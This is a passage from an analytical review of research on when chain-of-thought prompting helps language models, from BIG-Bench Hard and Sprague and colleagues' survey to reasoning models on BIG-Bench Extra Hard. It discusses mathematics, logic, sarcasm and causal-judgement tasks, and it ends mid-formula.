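CoT can help a great deal on simpler logic questions. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) asked models whether pairs of statements were consistent, such as "if A then always B" and "A, but not B". On one set of pairs, CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53 to 94 per cent. Answering takes a single comparison, so a chain that restates the two statements has nearly reached the answer.

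Chain-of-thought prompting can therefore add little even when the answer isn't a human judgement. It may add little whenever the written steps leave out the operation that decides the answer. For formal fallacies, a known procedure could divide that operation into smaller steps. It is less clear whether such a procedure exists for sarcasm or humour.

### Four explanations

Each of the usual explanations for the flat tasks makes a different prediction.

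| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The judgement can't be broken up | No set of steps helps, though a better model may do well without steps |
| The chain settles early on a plausible but wrong reason | Accuracy falls, and different steps can restore it |
| People disagree about the answers | Models level off well below full marks, with or without steps |
| Little room for improvement remains | The flat tasks are the ones with high scores under direct answering |

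Lack of room for improvement is the easiest explanation to reject, since text-davinci-003's scores were well below the maximum after correcting for guessing. It scored below the average human rater on snarks, ruin names and causal judgement. GPT-4 remained about ten points behind the average rater on causal judgement, but it overtook the average rater on snarks and ruin names without writing any reasoning, so a better model can evidently make those two judgements in one step.

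This comparison is rough because text-davinci-003 was given three exemplars per task and GPT-4 none, and the two teams used different prompts and scoring. OpenAI has also reported that BIG-Bench questions leaked into GPT-4's training data. The leak might have raised the scores on snarks and ruin names, but it clearly did not give GPT-4 the answers to causal judgement.

GPT-4's apparent gain from written steps also depends on which direct score is used. On snarks, Zhou and colleagues' scores imply a gain of 16 points, to 89 per cent, but the gain is only about one point if Mukherjee and colleagues' direct score of 87.6 per cent is a better estimate. On ruin names, the two teams' direct scores are close, at 90 and 89 per cent, so the drop to 80 per cent that Zhou and colleagues found with CoT is harder to attribute to the baseline.

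Disagreement among people is a better explanation for causal judgement, where scores have barely moved, though a plateau alone is weak evidence for it. The Sonnet model scored only a point higher than text-davinci-003, and the three newer models that Pawitan and Holmes tested scored 67 to 70 per cent with direct answering. But formal fallacies shows a similar plateau, between 56 and 68 per cent across the same models, even though logic determines its answers.

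Disagreement among people doesn't have to limit a model's score either. Suppose the answer key records the majority answer, and 70 per cent of people give that answer to each question. People who answer for themselves then average 70 per cent, as raters did on causal judgement. A model that predicts the majority answer could still score 100, as the best human rater did. Disagreement limits the score if the model answers as one individual would, or if the key differs from the majority answer. On snarks and ruin names, the average rater differed from the key on more than a fifth of the questions, but GPT-4 still scored close to 90 per cent.

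### Can a judgement be broken into steps?

*SarcasmBench* (2024) found CoT less effective for detecting sarcasm than for mathematics, and attributed this to sarcasm detection being holistic and intuitive rather than step-by-step. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* with a sequence of prompts written specifically for sarcasm. The model first identifies the surface sentiment of a text, then works out what the writer really means, and finally checks whether the two conflict.

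Across four sarcasm datasets, this sequence beat ordinary CoT by a wide margin on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the much smaller Llama 3-8B, it did about as well as ordinary CoT. Some steps can therefore help with sarcasm. However, the sequence doesn't fully divide the judgement, because working out what the writer intends is still a single step. It may help by directing the model to the writer's intent, which a general instruction to think step by step does not guarantee.

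Results on snarks support the same conclusion. text-davinci-003 scored 66 per cent when it had to give a program's result at once and 76 per cent when it wrote down the variables, a difference of about two standard errors. GPT-4 reached 97 per cent with a Self-Discover plan.

Disambiguation QA fits the claim better, since text-davinci-003 scored between 67 and 71 per cent with every method that let the model make the judgement. Pawitan and Holmes similarly found that Self-Discover plans raised first-answer accuracy on causal judgement by only one to four points.

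A chain can also fail to help because the model would have given the same answer without it. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, using texts that people had labelled with emotions or moral values. They chose these labels because people can reasonably disagree about them. They compared few-shot prompts that included expert-written reasoning with ones that gave only the labels. The best models gained little or nothing from the reasoning, although the smallest model improved greatly on emotions.

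To find out why, the team paired the exemplar texts with reasoning and labels drawn at random from other examples. The larger models' answers with proper CoT prompts were closer to their answers with these scrambled prompts than to the human labels. Their answers had depended largely on the models' existing tendencies, not on the evidence in the exemplars. Expert readers still judged the reasoning plausible and relevant in 90 to 99 per cent of cases for two of the larger models, even though the models routinely missed nuances such as sarcasm.

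Under this mechanism, accuracy should not change, which matches text-davinci-003's results on causal judgement and snarks. A chain that leads the model to a wrong reason should instead lower accuracy, as happened with the ruin names programs. The evidence from Chochlakis and colleagues is limited to 100 texts per dataset and includes no BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tasks.

### Tasks where deliberation makes people worse

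Liu and colleagues used psychology research to look for tasks where CoT does harm. They chose six types of task in which verbal thinking makes people perform worse, scaled up one experiment of each type, and tested models with and without CoT. The table gives their results for two models.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise strings from an artificial grammar (accuracy) | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
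| Recognise a face (accuracy) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Spot a logical inconsistency (accuracy) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups (accuracy) | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Choose the best of four similar apartments (accuracy) | 47% | 45% | 35% | 50% |

The first three tasks showed large and fairly consistent harm. In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. Most models did worse with CoT, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. All six models tested on the face task also did worse, although one model's drop was small enough to be due to chance. These tasks depend on patterns that are hard to put into words, so describing the patterns probably discards information the model could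 use.

The exceptions task is the clearest example of a plausible but wrong reason. The model had to learn which of two labels each of ten vehicles had, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80 per cent of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. With direct answering, GPT-4o usually got all ten right by the second or third round. With CoT, it still got about eight right after 15 rounds, the same score as relying on the 80 per cent feature alone. Strongly instructing the model to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the harm came from what the model reasoned about, not from writing out steps.

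The parallel with humans did not hold on the other three tasks. People with no training in logic become worse at spotting an inconsistency after trying to explain it away, but CoT greatly helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. CoT made no significant difference on the cup task. People do better at it when they imagine the tilting movement, which models presumably cannot do with or without CoT. In the apartment task, people struggle to remember dozens of statements, whereas a model has them all in its prompt and can add up the advantages. Most models improved with CoT, though Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer.

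Liu and colleagues had expected these differences between people and models to matter. They also acknowledge that their changes to the experiments may have removed the effect. Even with the failures included, human results were a useful guide to where CoT does harm. The team drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the 378 comparisons collected by Sprague and colleagues, and none had as large an average drop with CoT as the team's own 50 results.

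The six experiments bear only indirectly on BBH. None tests sarcasm, humour or judgements of blame, and the three in which chain-of-thought hurt performance have objectively correct answers. The experiments do show that a verbal rule can displace a better judgement, so the same explanation is credible for the ruin names task. They don't explain why scores on the other judgement tasks mostly stayed flat instead of falling by 10 or 20 points.

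### What happens when a model thinks again?

Pawitan and Holmes had three models answer causal judgement and formal fallacies questions directly, then prompted them with "Please think again carefully", whether or not the first answer was right. Both tasks have two options, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it.

| Task and model | First answer correct (%) | Second answer correct (%) | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) |
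|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal judgement** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 66 | 13 | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70 | 60 | 51 | 86 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68 | 45 | 80 | 100 |
| **Formal fallacies** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 66 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 45 | 83 | 98 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68 | 33 | 98 | 99 |

Suppose a model's accuracy on its first answers is *a*, and on reconsidering it changes a share *c* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Its second accuracy is then *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*, which is higher than the first only if *w*/*c* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). GPT-4 Turbo's first accuracy on causal judgement was 0.70, so to improve it had to change wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate of right ones. It changed them at 1.7 times the rate, and its accuracy fell by ten percentage points. On formal fallacies, Mistral reversed nearly every answer, and its accuracy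 fell from 68 to 33 per cent.

Much of this answer-changing seems to be a response to the wording of the request. When the prompt included a note that the team always asks for a double check, Mistral changed 71 per cent of its causal judgement answers instead of 87. When the same prompt followed a question about its confidence, Mistral changed only 1 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer on formal fallacies a confidence score of 100, yet changed 88 per cent of them after the simple request to think again.

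Answers that stayed the same when the model was asked again were more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo kept 39 per cent of its causal judgement answers, and 89 per cent of those were correct. On formal fallacies it kept only 12 per cent, and 93 per cent of those were correct. Asking again can therefore help to identify reliable answers, even when the second answers are worse overall.

These experiments test CoT only indirectly, because the prompts told the models to be brief and the second answer came with little or no written reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo first worked through a Self-Discover plan, it changed only 20 per cent of its causal judgement answers, and reconsidering raised its accuracy from 71 to 76 per cent. On formal fallacies, reconsidering still lowered its accuracy, from 74 to 57 per cent.

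## Does the same division appear on other benchmarks?

The same division mostly appears outside BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting raises accuracy greatly on mathematics and moderately on formal logic, but by at most a few points on most tests of knowledge or common sense. Some datasets don't fit this pattern, including a set of logic puzzles where CoT hardly helps and a set of questions about everyday facts where it helps most models.

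### The first results, from 2022

Wei and colleagues expected CoT to help most when the problem is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and accuracy with direct answering hardly improves as models grow. Their arithmetic results fit this expectation. With exemplars, CoT raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 34 to 92 per cent on MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, while accuracy on single-operation problems went from 91 to 89 per cent.

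They also tested commonsense reasoning. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions, such as where Sammy might go to find people. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need a fact or two and an inference, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The table shows the gains from CoT, in points, on both benchmarks and on two tasks from BIG-Bench, the collection BBH was drawn from.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Date understanding | Sports understanding |
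|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | −6.0 | −0.5 | +8.3 | +12.8 |
| Codex | −4.4 | +6.1 | +15.8 | +26.8 |
| PaLM 540B | +1.8 | +9.2 | +16.3 | +14.9 |

The third condition helps to explain the first column. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its direct-answering accuracy rose from 20 to 78 per cent on CommonsenseQA, but only from 5 to 18 per cent on grade-school mathematics. Sports understanding fits less well, because CoT still added 15 points even though direct answering had improved from 55 to 81 per cent.

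Kojima and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting without exemplars did not improve commonsense accuracy either. Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 69 to 65 per cent on CommonsenseQA but rose from 49 to 68 per cent on date understanding. Many of the commonsense chains were still logically sound, or wrong in ways a person could follow.

Their StrategyQA result also shows that a poor baseline can create an apparent gain. With one wording of the cue for the final answer, CoT raised the score from 12.7 per cent with direct answering to 54.8. The direct score was far below chance for yes-or-no questions, so the model was probably not giving answers in a usable form. With the plainer cue "The answer is", CoT lowered the score from 54.3 per cent to 52.3.

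### A survey of 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the literature. From all 4,642 papers at three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, they kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared CoT with direct answering on the same model and dataset, yielding 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts of one kind, the team used the best-performing one. They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without regard to the scores.

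CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, average accuracy was 45.5 per cent with direct answering and 56.9 per cent with CoT. On all other tasks, it was 56.1 per cent with direct answering and 56.8 per cent with CoT. Even this 0.7-point difference may overstate CoT's advantage, because CoT uses more computation. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

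The team also listed the ten largest gains outside the three categories, and BBH came first. It was on that list mostly because the team put it under "mixed datasets" for its variety of tasks, although much of it is algorithmic, arithmetic or logical. Individual tasks had misleading labels too. Navigate is labelled spatial reasoning, though the model solves it by adding up steps, and Temporal sequences is labelled temporal reasoning but requires deduction.

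Some of the other large gains have similar explanations. In one part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model must give moral verdicts on two separate scenarios and then pick the option that combines them. Combining the verdicts is a small symbolic task. A few gains remain unexplained, including one on CommitmentBank, a language-inference dataset, and one on getting models to state their confidence.

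### What counts as symbolic?

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it maps onto a "*natural*, *well agreed-upon* formal system". A function *f* turns the question *q* into a formal expression *S* = *f*(*q*), and a solver computes the answer from *S*. The product 12 × 4 is symbolic because arithmetic supplies both the notation and the solver. They would not count a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river one could catch water in an upright cup, because although someone could write a physical simulation for it, nobody would agree that this was the standard way to answer.

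They treat the distinction as a spectrum, with "semi-symbolic" tasks in the middle. MuSR, a set of long story problems, includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is always the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. This rule is formal, but the model has to infer from the story whether a quarrel, for example, amounts to a motive. The expression *S* therefore contains information that the question does not state explicitly.

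This definition does not depend on how many steps a problem takes or whether a model can carry them out. Formal fallacies is symbolic by this standard, yet chain-of-thought prompting did not improve text-davinci-003's performance on it.

### Twenty datasets and 14 models

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets without exemplars. Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy from 22.6 to 50.2 per cent on mathematics and from 45.2 to 56.1 per cent on symbolic tasks. Gains were much smaller in the other three categories: 4.2 points on knowledge, 2.0 on "soft reasoning" (common sense and language tasks that require more than simple inferences) and 0.9 on common sense.

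The table breaks down some of these averages. Its figures are means of the published model scores, and gains were calculated before rounding. The murder mysteries row covers 13 models.

| Dataset | What a question asks for | Category in the study | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | Mathematical | 32.1 | 84.4 | +52.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Mathematical | 21.7 | 49.3 | +27.6 |
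| BBH | The 23 tasks together | Symbolic | 50.3 | 65.6 | +15.3 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | The likeliest murderer | Soft reasoning | 61.9 | 72.3 | +10.4 |
| MuSR object placements | Where a character would look for an object | Soft reasoning | 49.1 | 57.6 | +8.5 |
| FOLIO | Whether a conclusion follows | Symbolic | 58.1 | 64.7 | +6.5 |
| StrategyQA | A yes-or-no inference from everyday facts | Common sense | 68.7 | 73.0 | +4.3 |
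| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | Common sense | 71.8 | 74.1 | +2.3 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | A schedule or grouping that obeys given rules | Soft reasoning | 25.9 | 28.0 | +2.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Mathematical | 23.6 | 23.7 | +0.1 |
| MuSiQue | A fact reached through other facts | Soft reasoning | 63.5 | 62.4 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Common sense | 79.2 | 77.9 | −1.3 |
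| MuSR team allocations | The best assignment of people to jobs | Soft reasoning | 56.0 | 53.3 | −2.6 |

Scores on BBH rose 15 points here, close to the 17 that text-davinci-003 gained with exemplars, so the size of the effect carried over to newer models and plainer prompts. Exemplars rarely changed which datasets showed gains. The wording of the instruction also made little difference, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, where the team compared four versions.

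The two rows that fit the symbolic account worst are GPQA and the LSAT puzzles, which come from the American law school entrance test. GPQA has four options per question, and the 14 models did about as well as guessing under both prompts, so its lack of gain is weak evidence about mathematics. Without GPQA, the average mathematical gain rises from 28 points to 37.

The LSAT puzzles are a more serious exception. In one, six of eight students give reports over three days, under rules such as "neither Olivia nor Robert can report in the afternoon". A computer could solve it by checking every schedule against the rules, so it seems symbolic by the team's own definition, although they classed the dataset as soft reasoning. Models gained two points and remained not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. As with formal fallacies, a procedure exists, but the models evidently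 did not carry it out reliably in their written steps.

### StrategyQA, MuSR and MuSiQue

Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gains in the three weaker categories could be due to chance, using 14 models and 13 datasets. Some of the 182 comparisons would look significant by luck, so the team divided the usual five per cent threshold by 182 and required a *p*-value below 0.00027. About a third of the comparisons (59) still showed a significant gain, including 26 on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, ten on StrategyQA and six on MuSR.

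The summary "CoT helps only with mathematics and logic" is therefore too strong. The threshold is also strict enough to miss real gains of two or three points, so CoT may have helped in some of the other 123 comparisons.

StrategyQA resembles sports understanding because the model recalls facts, such as the densities of a pear and of water, and then compares them. Weaker models mostly gained more. Mistral 7B gained 10 points and Claude 3 Haiku gained 8, while Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.5 and GPT-4o lost one. A strong model can apparently recall and compare such facts without writing them down. Sprague and colleagues similarly explain the modest average gain by noting that the questions have several steps but none is hard to carry out.

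On MuSR, the result depended on whether the prompt included an exemplar. Across the nine models that the team tested both ways, CoT lowered accuracy on team allocations by an average of five points without exemplars and raised it by ten with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, CoT lowered accuracy by less than two points without exemplars but raised it by almost 26 points, to 89 per cent, with one. The team attributes this to the final step, which is complicated to describe in an instruction but clear in a worked example. On this dataset, as on BBH, part of the apparent benefit of reasoning comes from showing the model the procedure.

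The results on MuSiQue count against the idea that written steps help because they save intermediate results. MuSiQue questions chain facts together, as in "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" The model needs the scientist to find the country and the country to find the capital, just as each step depends on the last in a series of swaps. Yet with chain-of-thought prompting, the average score fell slightly, and Qwen 2 72B dropped from 69 to 56 per cent. Perhaps training included enough such questions for models to do two or three familiar lookups in one pass, but the experiment did not test this.

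### The equals-sign test

MMLU and MMLU Pro accounted for nearly half of the significant gains, and both mix calculation with factual recall. To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues checked whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's CoT response. They had first trained a classifier on the words in both to predict where CoT would correct a wrong direct answer. They noticed the equals sign through this classifier, which was no more accurate than checking for the sign alone.

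Their best-known figure is that up to 95 per cent of the MMLU gain comes from questions with an equals sign. That is near the top of a wide range. The share is 94 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points, but 58 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Llama 2 7B. When the gains of all 14 models are added together, these questions account for 57 per cent of the total on MMLU and 89 per cent on MMLU Pro.

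The contrast is clearer per question because only about a tenth of MMLU questions fall in the equals-sign group. Dividing each group's contribution to the overall gain by its share of the questions gives the average gain within that group. The results are approximate because the published contributions are rounded.

| Model and benchmark | Questions with "=" (%) | Share of total gain (%) | Gain with "=" (points) | Gain without "=" (points) |
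|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 10.6 | 94 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU | 10.7 | 72 | 21 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 10.3 | 58 | 23 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.6 | 53 | 30 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 10.9 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU Pro | 44.1 | 97 | 39 | 1 |

Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's score by about 23 points on questions where an equation appeared and by two points on the rest. The questions without an equation still account for 42 per cent of its total gain because they make up nine-tenths of the set. Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, shows no such difference, perhaps because it often got the calculations wrong.

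An equals sign is a rough marker of symbolic reasoning. A chain that tracks three people swapping balls, works out who is lying, or combines two moral verdicts involves symbolic reasoning but would normally contain no "=". Some of the gain in the last column may therefore come from symbolic reasoning. A response can also contain an equals sign in a definition or a line of code without calculating anything.

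The marker also depends on what the model wrote, so the same question can fall in different groups for different models, and no one can sort it for certain until the model has written its chain of thought. A model may also be more likely to write an equation when it already knows how to solve the problem, which would increase the gain in that group. The test is good evidence of where past gains came from, but it is less useful for deciding in advance whether to ask for steps.

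### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kurtulush's 2026 experiment gave similar results on knowledge questions. Across three open models, CoT added between 2 and 5 points on MMLU and between 0 and 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Kurtulush had predicted that unnecessary steps might lower scores on such questions, but they did not. Direct answering already scored up to 95 per cent on ARC-Challenge, possibly because the questions were in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement.

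Code fits the division less well. Writing a Python function from a description is a highly formal task, but in the same experiment CoT raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and lowered it by 29 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. The direct condition was also unusual because the models still wrote whole functions. A program is itself a series of written steps, so adding prose before it differs from adding intermediate steps before a one-word answer.

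Legal reasoning combines formal rules with judgement about facts. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,389 Chinese insider-trading documents, most of them too complex for a one-word answer. The standard prompt already asked for a complete chain of reasoning. The CoT version added an order of analysis written by legal experts: how the inside information arose, who knew of it, who traded, and the penalty. The experiment therefore tests whether the experts' steps improve on the model's own, and its scores measure the quality of the reasoning rather than the accuracy of a verdict.

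One score was the share of points in the experts' analysis that a response covered. With the prescribed steps, coverage rose for all four models specialised in law and for six of the eight general ones. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 66 to 72 per cent, and an AI judge's score for its logical coherence rose from 68 to 89. But coverage fell by about three points for Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, and most models trained to reason also did worse. Models generally did better with steps they planned themselves than with the experts' steps.

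These results qualify the survey without contradicting it. In a field that is only partly formal, a procedure can improve what a model covers, much as the exemplar did on team allocations. The results do not show that lawyers would get more correct verdicts by asking for steps, because the models did not answer directly in any condition.

A similar division appears in models that take images as well as text. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compared direct answering with CoT on perception and reasoning tasks and found that CoT had inconsistent effects, with losses on perception. The extra steps likely distract the model from the image. These losses agree with the drop in face recognition that Liu and colleagues found, and they extend the division to visual perception tasks, which BBH does not contain.

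*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, recommends CoT for tasks with "strong symbolic, compositional, or multi-step structure". That is broader than the evidence supports, because CoT did not improve performance on MuSiQue, which is compositional and takes several steps.

CoT prompting still greatly improves the average accuracy of small open models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that it raised accuracy across 25 tasks from 46 to 69 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to 77 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B, though some tasks got worse. To test whether the full chain was necessary, they took the model's internal state at points along each chain, inserted it into the direct prompt, and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. From the states that worked and those that failed, they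 calculated a direction for each question and turned the direct prompt's final state towards it once, before the model wrote anything.

Accuracy rose to 85 and 86 per cent, with about a tenth as much text as CoT. This shows that the models can produce these answers without a long chain, even on tasks where CoT helps. They may still need the intermediate results, though, which the borrowed states may already contain. Nobody could use this as a prompting method, because finding the direction requires a chain and the correct answer.

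Such comparisons are becoming harder to run on newer models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that reasoning-specialised models write out steps whether or not the prompt asks for them. A prompt that prescribes a format may then interfere with how the model usually works. Omitting the request for steps no longer produces direct answers, so a small difference between two prompts may mean only that the model wrote out its reasoning under both.

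## Do models trained to reason still show the division?

Models trained to reason still show the division, but less cleanly than older models did under chain-of-thought prompting. On a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o by an average of 47 points on 14 procedural tasks, but it did no better on causal judgements and did worse on sarcasm. When researchers compare the same model with reasoning on and off, they find that reasoning helps a great deal with puzzles and mathematics, but its effects on questions about other people's beliefs and feelings are smaller and sometimes negative.

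### What reasoning training changes

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Developers usually train this behaviour with examples of long reasoning, rewards for correct final answers, or both.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared the written reasoning of 15 small open models, about half of them trained to reason. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 responses for nine kinds of behaviour. On competition mathematics, the reasoning models corrected themselves in 55 per cent of responses, against 13 per cent for the others. They considered alternatives in 43 per cent (against 13) and expressed doubt in 44 per cent (against 8). Both groups planned in just over 90 per cent of responses. Ordinary models already break a problem into steps, so the training mainly added checking, revising and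 trying other possibilities.

These habits help when a chain contains a mistake that the model can find. In mathematics responses where GPT-4o detected at least one failure, the reasoning models still reached the correct answer 41 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the other models. GPT-4o saw the correct answers while labelling, which may have influenced what it counted as a failure.

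Prompts can still change how a reasoning model works. When Nyandwi and colleagues told one small reasoning model to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on the same kind of mathematics fell from 84.8 to 80.2 per cent. When they instead told it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right domain knowledge and notice missing information, its accuracy rose to 90.6 per cent.

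Adding "Let's think step by step" has much less effect on models trained to reason. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) added the phrase to prompts for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. On easy questions, the models wrote about 10 per cent more reasoning, and their accuracy went from 96.7 to 96.4 per cent. On hard problems, accuracy went from 43.1 to 43.2 per cent. When prompted for only the answer, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,247 tokens of reasoning on the easy questions, compared with 1,588 under the standard prompt.

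To measure what the written reasoning contributes, researchers have to compare a reasoning model with a different model or use a hybrid model, whose reasoning they can switch off.

### Harder versions of the 23 tasks

Kazemi and colleagues released BIG-Bench Extra Hard in February 2025. It replaces each BBH task with a harder one that tests similar skills. Its questions are about six times as long on average, and one Gemini model's responses were about seven times as long. In object counting, for example, the model has to find the relevant objects in a very long list full of distractors.

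The table compares GPT-4o with o3-mini at its "high" reasoning setting.

| New task | BBH task it replaces | Guessing (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Object counting | 0 | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Finding meeting times | Temporal sequences | 0 | 0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Arithmetic with invented operations | Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
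| Repairing and querying tables | Penguins in a table | 0 | 0.5 | 59.5 | +59.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | Formal fallacies | 15.4 | 32.0 | 67.5 | +35.5 |
| Movie recommendation | Movie recommendation | 10 | 61.0 | 84.0 | +23.0 |
| Disambiguation QA | Disambiguation QA | 21 | 51.7 | 58.3 | +6.6 |
| Sports questions | Sports understanding | 0 | 25.0 | 26.5 | +1.5 |
| Puzzles in unfamiliar languages | Salient translation error detection | 0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | +1.5 |
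| Causal understanding | Causal judgement | 38 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0 |
| Cartoon captions | Ruin names | 10 | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Sarcasm | Snarks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

These differences show how much better a reasoning model did than an ordinary model already using chains of thought, rather than the gain from CoT itself, because GPT-4o could also write out steps.

Under the usual labels, o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4o averages 46 points on the replacements for the 11 algorithmic tasks and 18 on the replacements for the 12 natural-language tasks. However, date understanding, penguins in a table and coloured objects were procedural tasks labelled as natural-language. Counting their replacements with the algorithmic group changes the averages to 47 points for 14 tasks and 8 for the other nine. Zebra puzzles, movie recommendation and hyperbaton account for all of the advantage on those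 nine. On the other six, o3-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o on average.

Two of the three are procedural in their new form. Hyperbaton now requires the model to infer an invented adjective order from examples and apply it. Zebra puzzles require it to find an arrangement that fits a list of clues, much like the LSAT puzzles on which ordinary CoT prompting added only two points. Solving them usually means trying an arrangement, finding a contradiction and going back. Models trained to reason do this more often, which may be why o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. Some logic tasks that gained little from short chains may therefore gain a lot from longer ones.

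Movie recommendation is an exception. The model has to choose, from several sets of films, the one whose films would all appeal to a group of people. No agreed procedure exists for this, yet o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 23 points. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 59.5 per cent, slightly below GPT-4o, so o3-mini's result may owe more to something specific to that model than to reasoning in general. DeepSeek-R1 also gained little or nothing over GPT-4o on sarcasm, captions and causal understanding, with scores of 28.5, 20.0 and 54.5 per cent.

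Sports understanding had the largest CoT gain of any natural-language task in the original suite, but o3-mini shows almost no advantage on its replacement. The new questions require far more knowledge of sport, and each combines a main question with several sub-questions. Extra reasoning steps help little if a model doesn't know the relevant facts.

### Sarcasm and blame

Each sarcasm question in the new benchmark has three replies from Reddit, and the model must classify all three correctly. If it classifies each reply correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a question right with probability *p*³. On that assumption, GPT-4o's score of 38.5 per cent implies that it classified about 73 per cent of individual replies correctly, compared with 62 per cent for o3-mini. The gap between their sarcasm scores is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise.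 The seven-point gap on cartoon captions is less than two standard errors.

On causal understanding, the six strongest models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, scored between 52 and 54.5 per cent. Most of the questions ask how people would judge a story, and a model can answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". The correct answer is "ambiguous" when 25 human raters split fairly evenly.

Kazemi and colleagues found that one ordinary model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous cases. In the one it got right, Billy and Suzy arrive in a room at the same time and set off a motion detector that needs only one person. Asked whether Billy caused it to go off, fifteen raters said yes and ten said no. The model chose "ambiguous" because the detector would have gone off without Billy, and its explanation did not address whether people would disagree. Longer reasoning about the mechanism would not necessarily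 help a model predict the raters' answers.

### How far to trust the comparison

GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than reasoning. If o3-mini is the smaller model, as its name suggests, it may have learned less about humour and tone. Size seems to matter for sarcasm, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 37.5 per cent and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 27.0. The drop on sarcasm is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself hurts performance.

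Kazemi and colleagues may also have widened the gaps on procedural tasks by how they built the benchmark. They made each task harder until two Gemini models, one ordinary and one trained to reason, both scored below 70 per cent. Lengthening a list makes counting harder and can push an ordinary model's score close to zero, which leaves more room for a reasoning model to do better. Sarcasm and humour tasks can't be made harder so simply. In general, o3-mini's advantage grew with the length of the questions and the amount of reasoning they seemed to need, so some of the division may be between long tasks and short ones.

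Some scores also fall below chance. DeepSeek-R1 got 6 per cent on shuffled objects, where guessing gives 14, and 8 per cent on zebra puzzles, where guessing gives 15. In most such cases, the model's output degenerated before it reached an answer, so these scores measure both whether it could finish and whether it could reason.

The benchmark's headline score adds a further complication because it is a harmonic mean. For accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₂₃ in per cent, it is

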